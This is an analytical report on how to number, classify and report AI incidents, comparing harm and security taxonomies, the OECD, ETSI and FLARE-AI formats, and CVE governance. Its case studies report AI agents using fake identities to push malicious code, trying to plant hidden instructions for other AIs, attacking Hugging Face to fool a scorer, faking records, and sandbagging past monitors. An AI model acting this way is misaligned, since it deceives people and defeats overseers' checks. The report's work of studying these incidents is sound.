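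A shared number would help readers follow the AISI case. The institute published its report on 4 August. Anthropic mentioned the case on 31 August, said in September that its assessment of the other four incidents did not cover it, and published a separate assessment on 23 October alongside an independent one. Readers have to work out from the descriptions which documents concern the AISI test and which concern Anthropic's own. The visa applications are even harder to follow because Anthropic withheld the agencies' names. An identifier contains no information about the event, so Anthropic could have used the same number in its public report and its private notices to the agencies without publicly naming them.

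Event numbers still need a rule for where one event ends and the next begins, as the argument over OpenAI's dates shows. It would be safer to start with narrow events and record the links between them. The message boards in training, the attack on Hugging Face and the actions of 19 July would then have three numbers, and each entry would link to the others. If investigators later decided that two of these were one event, they could merge the entries, and both old numbers would still lead to the merged entry. Splitting a broad entry is harder, because a reader of an old report cannot tell which part its author meant. With narrow events, a company with several small failures would have a higher total than a company with one enormous failure, so the total should not serve as a safety score.

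The total also depends on how thoroughly people look, so a developer that searches less would have fewer incidents to number. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. After the fourth came to light, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed 9.2 million of them in a second stage, and the search found no other incidents of similar or worse severity. A separate report a month later covered less severe cases, such as the visa applications.

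Common Malware Enumeration is a discouraging precedent for numbering AI incidents, because it numbered malware outbreaks and people soon stopped needing the numbers. But AI incidents have stayed under investigation for longer. The AISI case produced new findings eleven weeks after the first report, and METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents runs for an initial eight weeks. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and then examine how the most serious ones arose in training and deployment. An incident could get an event number on the first day of that process, long before anyone knows whether there is an underlying flaw to number.

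## Class names for agent failures and misalignment

An event number would let a researcher find every report about the Hugging Face break-in. To find other break-ins by AI agents, the researcher would need a class name, which many incidents can share. Many class names exist, but they come from taxonomies that sort failures in different ways. Some sort by the harm that followed, and others by the attacker's technique, the point at which an agent's work went wrong, or why the agent acted as it did.

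Reporting forms differ in the same way. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, three sort reports by harm, three by type of flaw, two by attackers' tactics, two by impact and one by domain. Some use more than one taxonomy, and three use none. OpenAI runs two of the 12 systems. It sorts content reports by harm and vulnerability reports by type of flaw, so a problem reported through both ends up in two unrelated classes.

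### What the taxonomies sort

The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* extends CSET's harm taxonomy, which AIID's annotators apply. It keeps ten categories based on CSET's and adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's grasp of what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The tracker rates every incident in AIID in all 13 categories, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic, so one incident can count under several kinds of harm.

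AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation, separates external harms to individuals, society or the environment from internal harms, such as financial, legal or reputational damage. If a faulty chatbot damages a company's reputation, that is a harm under AIAAIC's scheme, but it does not clearly fit any of the harms in the OECD's definition of an incident.

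The repository also records harms that no AI system's behaviour caused. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) object to an entry about smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre, arguing that no AI application caused the smog. The entry makes sense in a record of harm done by the AI industry, but anyone studying how AI systems fail would have to remove it.

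Outsiders can often check what harm an agent caused, so harm is a practical basis for classes, but they can learn little about the AI system from it. An agent that deletes a customer's files because an attacker tricked it does the same harm as one that deletes them to free up disk space.

Security researchers sort by attack instead. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents*, start from three properties an attack can threaten: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Copying a model without permission threatens confidentiality, and altering an input to change the model's output threatens integrity. Poisoning the training data also threatens integrity, or availability if the model's performance falls too low, so the class can depend on how well the attack works. For tagging particular attacks, the paper points to MITRE's ATLAS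 framework. All these classes cover attacks on AI systems, whereas at Hugging Face AI agents were the attackers, and no human had told them to attack.

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, classifies agents' own failures. Its developers studied seven systems of cooperating language-model agents on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 types of failure, which they grouped into specification issues, task verification and "inter-agent misalignment". The last means a breakdown between agents, for example when one ignores what another has told it. Elsewhere in AI safety, misalignment means a mismatch between an AI system and the people who build or use it.

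The two meanings can lead to opposite conclusions about the same case. METR describes the agents in the Hugging Face case handing out assignments, vetoing each other's plans and signing messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. Their coordination sometimes broke down, but together they achieved things none could have achieved alone. A coder using MAST might find little misalignment between these agents, even though their cooperation made the case so serious.

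Some classes name the cause of a failure, such as reward hacking, deception or scheming (when an AI system covertly pursues a goal that its developers do not share). These names are common in misalignment research but rarely appear in general incident taxonomies. Agarwal and Nene propose a taxonomy for infrastructure, such as telephone networks and power grids, with four causes of failure: misconfiguration, errors in predicting when equipment needs maintenance, security vulnerabilities and human error. An agent that pursues something its developers never intended fits none of these, unless the person classifying the incident treats the agent's training as a human error.

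### One incident under three taxonomies

The test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions shows how widely the results can differ. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm.

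The table applies three sets of class names to AISI's account. The classifications follow from the published definitions and are not the organisations' own.

| What agents did | Harm, on the MIT tracker's scale | AI security, under Bieringer and colleagues' taxonomy | Misalignment, in Anthropic's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed malicious code and used fake identities to get it approved | Negligible | Outside the taxonomy | Recklessness |
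| Tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems to carry out | Negligible | Unclear | Recklessness |
| Left messages and accounts for other agents to use | Negligible | Outside the taxonomy | Neither term clearly fits |

The incident would rank at the tracker's lowest harm level, which includes incidents with no reported harm. But AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance. A search for severe incidents would miss this one only because a volunteer was careful.

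Bieringer and colleagues exclude offensive uses of AI from their taxonomy, so it does not cover the attack on the open-source project. The hidden instructions are harder to classify because the intended victims were AI systems. The paper defines an AI security incident as requiring harm, but a note to the definition suggests that it also covers vulnerabilities and the results of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Careful coders could therefore disagree about whether to exclude the hidden instructions or include them as a threat to integrity.

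The agents' conduct counts as the problem only in the misalignment column. Even that column does not distinguish the fake identities from the hidden instructions, although AISI had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way. Anthropic's other term, biased reasoning, might also apply, but that depends on what the agents believed. When AISI published the report, it could not say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

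### The developers' own vocabulary

AI developers and evaluators rarely use these taxonomies to describe unwanted behaviour. They use their own terms, some of them carefully defined. Several of OpenAI's terms come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model. Many of the terms refer to the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

| Term | Used by | Meaning | What a coder has to establish |
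|---|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned action | AISI | Acting beyond the limits of the test | What the test allowed |
| Recklessness | Anthropic | A tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm | What the model did and what harm was possible |
| Biased reasoning | Anthropic | Interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that favour justifying one's actions | What evidence the model had and how it read it |
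| Verbalized metagaming | OpenAI | Reasoning in the chain of thought about grading, rewards or monitoring, and not only about the task | What the chain of thought contains |
| Oversight gaming | OpenAI | Acting on such reasoning in a way that would undermine what a test result is supposed to mean | That the reasoning led to the action |
| Sandbagging | OpenAI | Strategically underperforming in a test | That the model could have done better and held back |

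The terms overlap, as the Hugging Face case shows. The agents tried to get passing scores on tasks they had not properly completed, which METR calls cheating. This was also an attempt at reward hacking. It seems to fit OpenAI's definition of oversight gaming too, because the agents acted on their beliefs about the grader in ways that would have made a pass meaningless. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* uses more neutral phrases, such as "agents' activity" and "model behavior". Someone looking for similar cases would need to search for all of these terms, and the neutral ones would return almost everything.

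"Deception" has the opposite problem, because one word covers several kinds of conduct. At AISI, an agent lied to a person. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that agents frequently reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by humans. A count of deceptive agents would be very large or very small depending on whether fooling a program qualifies as deception.

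The meaning of "reckless" is also not fully settled. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions" in pursuit of a user's goals, and that studies of its internal workings indicated that it was aware of transgressing. The September definition of recklessness does not require awareness. A coder who took the word in its everyday sense, as knowingly running a risk, would apply it to fewer cases than the definition covers.

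Even "unsanctioned" takes some judgement to apply, because a coder has to decide what the agent should have understood without being told. In Anthropic's four incidents, none of the prompts stated which systems were part of the exercise. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

Definitions can change quickly, too. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September and revised the names and substance of its section on metagaming six days later. In the revision, OpenAI stressed that it was measuring only the metagaming that models put into words. The figures therefore omit cases where a model takes the grader into account without writing this down.

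### How well coders agree

If two people can't apply a class name in the same way, counts that use it will depend on who did the counting. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which compares two coders' agreement with the agreement they would reach by chance, so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

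Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when a behaviour is rare. If two coders each flag 5 percent of transcripts at random, they will agree on 0.05² + 0.95², or about 90 percent, of the transcripts, nearly always because neither has flagged anything. Kappa in this case is 0, despite the high agreement.

MAST has a kappa of 0.88, which is very high. Six expert annotators worked on the taxonomy, and its developers arrived at the 14 failure modes through a series of agreement studies. This is a good way to write clear definitions, but the kappa measures agreement among people who had helped develop them. People who had only the written definitions might agree less. The annotators were also labeling ordinary failures on benchmark tasks, and seldom had to decide whether an agent was hiding something.

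There is less evidence on how consistently people classify AI incidents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses an AI model to assign its harm ratings, and reports that the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. It has not yet published the figures, which matter because this result means little if the experts often disagree. Bieringer and colleagues had three of their authors tag existing incidents with a draft of their taxonomy, then fixed the flaws this exposed. That was a sensible way to improve the draft, but it cannot show how well people outside the team would agree.

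METR's investigation offers a rough comparison between coding what agents wanted and coding what they did. METR used an AI model to search the transcripts and found clear interest in altering the record of the agent's own actions in at least 20 percent of them. Some of its earlier estimates were around 50 percent, but they used looser criteria that also counted other ways of interfering with the scorer. METR found clear evidence that an agent had actually faked part of the record in 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, and expected the true figure to be somewhat higher. Both figures are inexact, but the estimate of interest depended much more on how the question was worded.

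### The case against naming motives

People need a class name soon after an incident, when they have the least evidence. Logs usually show what an agent did. To find out why, investigators have to interpret its chain of thought and run experiments, and they may disagree or change their minds. If the class name includes the motive, investigators have to reclassify the incident each time they change their minds about the motive, which also changes the number of incidents counted in each class.

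On 30 July, Anthropic described the first three of its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models' reasoning regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. Within six weeks, in September, it reclassified them as misalignment and admitted that it had relied too heavily on Claude's own account of its beliefs. The name "unauthorised access to other organisations' systems" would have been accurate for all three both before and after the change.

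Anthropic changed its mind because of experiments it had not had time to run in July. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model the responses Mythos 5 had received from outside systems, one at a time and without context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the responses came from real systems. This is good evidence that the task had biased how the model interpreted the responses, but nobody could have had this evidence on the day of the incident.

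Investigators can also disagree about a single action. One agent in the Hugging Face case used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository, labelled to look like a harmless diagnostic test. METR considers this plainly malicious and deceptive. The first analysis of the transcript, which an AI model produced for METR, did not make that clear. A second analysis suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the change and the agent might have thought that the owner had too. All three accounts fit the same description of what the agent did.

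The chain of thought can mislead automated coders as well. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led the monitors to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody could be harmed. A classifier that assigned motives from the same text would probably have made the same mistake.

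This kind of evidence may also be getting weaker. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI also judged the model better aligned overall, so there may be less to incriminate it. But a coder cannot easily tell whether such information is missing because the model did nothing wrong or because it left the information out.

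### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

METR's findings on the Hugging Face attack are a good test of this argument because METR had far more evidence about motive than investigators usually get. The Decoder reported that OpenAI first said the agents had broken in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test. A month later, METR concluded that the agents seemed to have been more interested in how the test was scored.

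The test, ExploitGym, required each agent to break into a piece of software through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret string of data. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the secret strings without breaking into anything. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its string by another route, so they looked for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn about this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never put in place.

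METR had an AI model tag the apparent reasons of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
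| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents averaged nearly four reasons each, and at least 86 of them must have had both of the top two. When METR's AI model picked one primary motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. METR warns that the two were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want records of other attempts to learn about the scorer. METR also did not have time to check the tags closely. The model that did the tagging, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the models involved in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

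These results support the argument against narrow motive names. "Answer theft" would have looked right in July but doubtful by the end of August, though it might still have fit about a third of the agents. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting and share it.

The broader name "reward hacking" would have worked better, because it would still have applied after METR's findings. Whether the agents were looking for the answers or the scoring method, most of them were trying to pass without doing the task as intended. Names based on motive are a problem partly because they are too specific, and a broader class can be more stable.

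But even the coarse class, reward hacking, describes the group better than it describes some of its members. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help others cheat. One told another to go ahead with such an experiment only if it would accept "permadeath". Some of the volunteers thought they had already lost their chance of a pass, which makes the sacrifice smaller, but an agent that gives up its own score to help others cheat is still an unusual example of reward hacking.

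### Why researchers still need causes

Names that describe only an agent's behaviour would leave out its cause, which researchers most need to know to prevent the next incident. An agent can take the same action because it is confused, because someone instructed it to, or because training gave it a goal that nobody intended. Each cause needs a different remedy. METR called on companies to examine their most serious incidents and the "motives" behind them, according to The Decoder.

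The Hugging Face attack could involve all three causes. The agents were wrong about the scorer, and a quarter of those that METR's AI model tagged were apparently acting on an assignment or sharing out work. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some cases, which might explain why they accepted such requests so readily. Investigating this was outside METR's agreement with OpenAI. If the training is a cause, developers may need to change how they train agents to cooperate, because correcting the agents' beliefs about the scorer would not remove the tendency to accept such requests.

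Anthropic's incidents show even more clearly what a purely behavioural name would hide. In the three that it studied closely, Claude models attacked real systems for different stated reasons:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, since the two shared a name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
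- The internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica.
- Mythos 5 insisted that it was in a simulation, and in the experiments it stood down only when the evidence to the contrary was unambiguous.

Clearer rules about authorisation would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but they look like a much weaker remedy for Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. If the list had only one entry, "attacked a real system", both cases would be classed as the same problem.

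The two arguments conflict only if one name has to describe both the behaviour and the motive. People can search and count by a class that describes the behaviour, and record the motive separately with the date, the evidence and the name of whoever made the judgement. Anthropic could then have changed its explanation in September without moving the incidents to another class. Malware analysts already work this way when they record a file's hash as a fact and its family name with "medium" confidence.

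Sandbagging is an exception because a model that deliberately does badly in a test can look like one that is not good enough. Without a claim about motive, developers can record only a poor result. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. Developers will need experiments to identify such cases, and they can't apply the class name until they have evidence about motive.

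## Common report formats, and what they leave unnamed

Recording what an agent did separately from why it did it requires a report format with a place for each. The OECD, the standards body ETSI and FLARE-AI all proposed common formats between early 2025 and July 2026. Any of these would make reports from different organisations easier to compare, but none provides a shared identifier when two organisations independently report the same incident.

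### The OECD's 29 criteria

The OECD wanted governments to agree on a format before building their own reporting systems because aligning the systems afterwards would be "costly and inefficient", according to Perset and colleagues. They began with four existing schemes: the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database (AIID), an OECD portal for product recalls and the OECD's monitor of AI incidents in the news. From these they collected 88 "criteria", or pieces of information that a report could include, and cut them to 29.

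Ten criteria, including the country and the affected groups, are on the list because they appear in at least three of the four schemes. Perset and colleagues chose the other 19 to fill gaps, such as who is submitting the report and whether the incident is linked to the system's training data. Choosing these took more judgement than counting schemes did. *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, an OECD blog post, notes that feedback from policymakers and AI experts also shaped the selection.

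Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory:

- a title
- a description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- information about the submitter
- supporting material
- severity
- the type of harm

A report can be complete under the OECD's rules without giving the date, the country, the name of the AI system or the organisation that developed or deployed it. This makes reports of the same event harder to match, because two people who saw it may well disagree about its severity but should agree on when it happened and whose system was involved.

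One reason for the OECD's choice is that a member of the public may not know which company's model is behind a chatbot, so a strict form would exclude some useful reports. Another is that the OECD designed the framework mainly to help policymakers see patterns of harm, and for that they need the type of harm and its severity.

The lack of an identifier is harder to explain. The OECD's own monitor, one of the four starting points, gives every entry an ID number, but none of the 29 criteria is a number. Although a number from the monitor would identify only an entry in that database, a field for it would let another organisation state which entry it was writing about.

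The OECD's listing, *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*, marks the framework as active and non-binding, so governments need not use it. Longpre and colleagues report that some countries, such as the Netherlands, use it to share information internally, but the OECD had not yet turned it into a form for the public.

### ETSI's directory and record

ETSI published its AI Common Incident Expression specification in March 2026. Part 1 describes a directory that helps people find AI incident reports, wherever their owners keep them. Each entry describes a resource, such as a repository of reports, a technical specification or another directory. Five of an entry's seven fields are required: the format version and the resource's type, name, address and contact. Because one directory can list others, anyone can copy a directory and add to it without asking a central authority. ETSI took this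 design from GCVE, a decentralised system for numbering software vulnerabilities.

A reader can use the directory to find a repository but not a particular incident inside it. Part 1 defines an "AI common incident expression identifier", a string of letters and numbers that uniquely identifies an AI incident. But neither the directory nor Part 2's record for a single incident has a field for this identifier, and ETSI does not explain who would issue it.

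European law could make this a practical problem. Part 1 quotes the EU's AI Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the authorities of the member states where it occurred. The provider may send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. If an incident occurred in two countries, one company could therefore produce four records of it, two for each country. In ETSI's format, only the wording of the title and description would show that all four described the same incident.

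ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) turns the OECD's criteria into a record that computers can exchange. The record has 30 fields, one for each of the 29 criteria and one for the format version. Eight are required: the version and the seven criteria that the OECD requires. ETSI also lists a third part, a "Security Container", because it found that people working on AI safety need different information from people working on AI security.

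The record does not match the OECD's list exactly:

| Field | OECD's options | ETSI's options |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster | Serious hazard, hazard, incident, serious incident, incident |
| Task of the AI system | Eight tasks, including content generation | The same list without content generation |
| Amount of harm | Includes the number of affected stakeholders | Has the single word "quantification" instead |
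| Type of harm | Public interest and critical infrastructure are one option | They are two options |

The omission of "disaster" from the severity list looks like a mistake, since part 1 defines an AI disaster and the list has "incident" twice. A reporter could type the word in, because the main text allows free-form answers in this field. But part 2 also contains a schema, which software uses to check whether a record is valid, and the schema lists only the fixed options. The schema also allows only one answer in several fields where the main text allows more than one.

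The main text defines the required field for supporting material as the address of the evidence, but the schema describes it as the organisations that developed or deployed the AI system. The printed schema also lacks some commas and closing quotation marks, so software cannot load it without corrections.

ETSI can easily fix these mistakes in a later version, but they show how readily two versions of a long list come to differ, even when one organisation is deliberately copying the other. Part 2 leaves "disaster" and "content generation" out of its schema, then a few pages later reprints the OECD's original table, which includes both.

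### FLARE-AI: one report for many recipients

FLARE-AI is meant to replace the separate forms people fill in when a flaw affects several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems, whose forms have between 7 and 53 fields. The number of required fields ranges from four, on OpenAI's form for security vulnerabilities, to between 18 and 20, on a form from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Only three of the systems accept anonymous reports.

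The forms also omit details that recipients need. AI developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model's version and how the user accessed the model. People can use Claude, for example, on a website, through Anthropic's programming interface or inside another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave these details to an open text box. Only two forms, from Google and the CERT Coordination Center, ask whether the reporter has already made the flaw public or is about to.

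Between June and August 2025 the researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, incident databases and security agencies. Those who file reports wanted a short form, and those who receive them wanted more detail. The compromise is a form that changes according to the answers. It opens with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
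3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the reporter answers "yes" to the third question, the report ends and the form directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The answers to the other two questions determine which of four types the report belongs to: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. The reporter then sees only the questions that apply. Six fields are required, and the longest version of the form has 30.

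FLARE-AI can convert a finished report into the formats of other organisations, including CISA, the CERT Coordination Center and the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID). This saves reporters from retyping the report, but it can't add facts they left out. It also can't reliably translate a class of harm into a taxonomy that divides harms differently.

FLARE-AI gives each report its own identifier, a long string of letters and digits. If a reporter sends one report to five companies, all five receive the same string and can tell that they have the same report. This is an improvement on five separate forms. But a second person who finds the same flaw gets a new string, and FLARE-AI cannot compare the two reports because by default it does not store them. During the consultation, security researchers warned that reports with only slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested using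 software to detect reports with similar meanings.

The sample report in the paper describes an attack that extracted part of the inner workings of OpenAI's models. The description names two models, ada and babbage, but the field for the affected system contains only GPT-3.5-Turbo. A researcher who searched that field for ada would not find the report.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Anthropic, Google and others had advised on the design, but advising does not commit them to accepting its reports.

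Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, the platform the CERT Coordination Center uses to handle vulnerabilities that affect several companies. Experts there review each report, look for other products with the same weakness and can issue a CVE number. A flaw of the kind CVE covers could therefore get a shared number after review, but an event such as a false report to the police would not.

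### Filling in the ETSI record

The 20 visa applications that an Anthropic model sent to the US State Department are a fair test of ETSI's record, because several outlets described them and nobody disputes the main facts. EconoTimes says the applications were for nonimmigrant visas. *當 AI 自己去申請美國簽證，誰要負責？* (hy_c, 2026), a Taiwanese forum post that summarises press coverage, reports that Anthropic found the applications by reviewing transcripts, told the State Department and the White House, stopped using some public tests and moved the rest offline.

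The table shows the most relevant fields, filled in from these accounts. An asterisk marks a required field. The entries are based on a plausible reading of ETSI's instructions, and Anthropic did not write them.

| Field | Entry | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Title* | AI model submitted US visa applications during testing | Every reporter will word it differently |
| Description* | The whole story in free text | None |
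| Relation to the incident* | Direct cause, human error or both | The model chose to use the live site, but Anthropic had left it within reach |
| Submitter* | Anthropic, as developer | None |
| Supporting material* | Link to Anthropic's report of 9 October | That report does not name the State Department |
| Severity* | Hazard, at most | No fixed option for an event that was unlikely to cause harm |
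| Type of harm* | Public interest, perhaps | No fixed option for "none" |
| Date of first occurrence | May 2026 | The format calls for a day, and the August applications have no field |
| Country | United States | None |
| AI product | Unnamed model | Nobody can match it by model |
| Developer | Anthropic | None |
| Affected parties | Government | The field does not record which part of government |
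| Business function | Research and development, or citizen service | Depends on whether the incident happened at Anthropic or at the State Department |
| Task of the AI system | Goal-driven organisation | No fixed option for operating a website |
| Autonomy | High, with no human in the loop | None |
| Action taken | Prevention and mitigation | The schema permits only one |

The record can hold the whole story, but much of it fits only in the description. That includes the number of applications, the second batch in August, the practice page that led the model to the live site, and the fact that the State Department processed none of the applications. The record has no field for whether the incident happened during a test or for how Anthropic discovered it. Researchers would want both facts before comparing companies' totals.

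Some required fields make the record less accurate. Software that follows the schema would reject a record that didn't name a type of harm, even if the reporter believed there had been none. If the reporter entered harm to the public interest just to get the record accepted, a researcher who later counted such harms would include it.

The ETSI specification also has no rule for how many records to file. Anthropic could file one record for all 20 applications, one for May and another for August, or 20 separate records, and any of these would follow the specification.

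#### Matching a second report

Suppose someone else files a second record after reading Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026). The item quotes one sentence from the *New York Times*, which mentions the visa applications, the fake homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, and attempts to get into a range of government websites. The second record would have the same developer, country and affected party as the first, but probably no date for the events, because the sentence gives none.

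Anyone who read both descriptions would see that they overlap. In Mann and Christey's terms, the second record subsumes the first, because it covers the visa applications and other events. The fixed fields alone would not show this, because a record of only the homicide tip would also list Anthropic as the developer, the United States as the country and government as the affected party. Software that compared only these fields could easily match the visa applications to the wrong event.

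IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026) attributes both the homicide tip and the visa applications to "an Anthropic AI model", so a person who relied on that article could reasonably file them as a single incident involving a single model. The model's name might distinguish the two events, since hy_c attributes the tip to Claude Haiku 4.5 and describes the visa applications separately.

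A second organisation's report can be matched to the first only because the visa applications were so unusual that a few words identify them. If journalists had not supplied the details missing from Anthropic's public report, a State Department record about 20 strange visa applications would have had little in common with an Anthropic record about a "sensitive form".

### Format first or identifier first

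Supporters of agreeing on a format first can point out that nobody can match reports that lack the necessary facts. An identifier does not help much, because whoever decides which reports should share one needs to know when the event happened and whose system was involved. If organisations collect different facts for five years, a later agreement will not recover the ones that nobody wrote down. The OECD's warning about the consequences of waiting is strongest on this point.

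The argument for starting with an identifier is that long forms give people more to disagree about. Mann and Christey kept the first CVE entries to a name and a short description for this reason. ETSI's trouble in copying the OECD's list supports their choice, and so does the visa case. The difficult entries in the visa record, such as severity, type of harm and relation to the incident, mostly require judgement, but an organisation could have numbered the event without settling any of them.

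Language models have also weakened the case for a detailed form. They can extract the date and the developer from a free-text description and suggest which other reports concern the same event. Mann and Christey had no such help in 1999. But a model can't extract a fact the reporter left out, so a form still needs fields for the few facts needed to match reports.

The evidence favours pairing an identifier with a very short report format. For an event, the required fields could be a description, the approximate dates, the developer (or "unknown") and the numbers of any related records. Severity, harm and cause could be optional, and investigators could add them later. This would not require a new standard. Perset and colleagues expect other organisations to adapt the OECD's framework, for example by making more of its criteria mandatory. ETSI's record already has fields for the date and the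 developer. ETSI would have to make both mandatory, relax the rules on severity and harm, and add one field for the incident's own identifier and another for related identifiers.

Policymakers would at first get fewer figures for comparing harm. This loss is smaller than it seems, because figures from fields that reporters fill in differently are not really comparable. The new fields would also stay empty until an organisation began issuing the numbers, and neither the OECD's framework nor ETSI's specification names one to do so.

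## Who assigns the names, and who has to use them

Several hundred organisations can issue CVE numbers, and they all add to one list. This works because MITRE keeps the list, the US government pays for it, and everyone who issues numbers follows the same rules. A list of AI incidents would also need a maintainer, a funder and shared rules, and companies would need a reason or a duty to use its numbers.

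### How CVE is run

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, pays for CVE, and MITRE runs it day to day with guidance from a board. Tod Beardsley, a board member, described the arrangement in a July 2026 article for his employer, the security company runZero. The board had 21 full members and three liaisons, many of them from American software companies, and CISA appointed none of them. CISA held three of the 24 seats, but Beardsley thought it had more influence than that suggests because it paid for everything. The board had limited power over MITRE, and he wrote that he was "desperate" for the authority to make MITRE update the programme's website and insist on better data.

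The CVE Program's August *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) name members from Microsoft, Red Hat, Broadcom and GitHub alongside staff of CISA, MITRE and the standards agency NIST. Companies whose products have flaws on the CVE list therefore help govern it.

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers, each within an agreed scope. Many are software suppliers that number the flaws in their own products. Organisations called Roots recruit and support groups of CNAs. For example, the CVE Program announced that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had become the Root for EU authorities and Europe's national response teams. MITRE is also the numbering authority of last resort, and both suppliers and people who find flaws can apply to it for a number. A flaw may therefore still be listed even if its supplier ignores it.

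NIST separately adds severity scores and other details to CVE records in its National Vulnerability Database, but it has struggled to keep up. According to a critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry*, CVE submissions grew by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and in 2026 NIST gave much of its backlog the lowest priority. People could still use the CVE numbers of vulnerabilities that NIST had not analysed. If NIST had also issued the numbers, its backlog could have delayed them too.

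AI developers have started to assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own software. Callahan (2026), in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority on 28 July 2026, the 282nd in the United States. OpenAI was already one. OpenAI's (2025) policy for assigning CVE numbers excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other unwanted model behaviour. It also excludes misconfigurations and, generally, problems on OpenAI's own servers.

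Most of the AI failures relevant here would get no number under that policy. The flaw that let OpenAI's agents exchange messages before the Hugging Face break-in would not qualify because it was in a system that OpenAI ran for itself. The misconfiguration behind Anthropic's four incidents would not qualify either, nor would the models' recklessness. OpenAI's exclusions are reasonable for a list of software vulnerabilities, but they mean that AI developers cannot use their new role in CVE to number AI incidents.

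### The funding scare of April 2025

In April 2025 MITRE warned that federal funding for CVE was about to end. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports that MITRE confirmed this on a Tuesday, the day before the money was due to run out, and that CISA extended the contract late that night. CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months* reports that the extension was for 11 months, under a contract worth $57.8 million with options running to March 2026.

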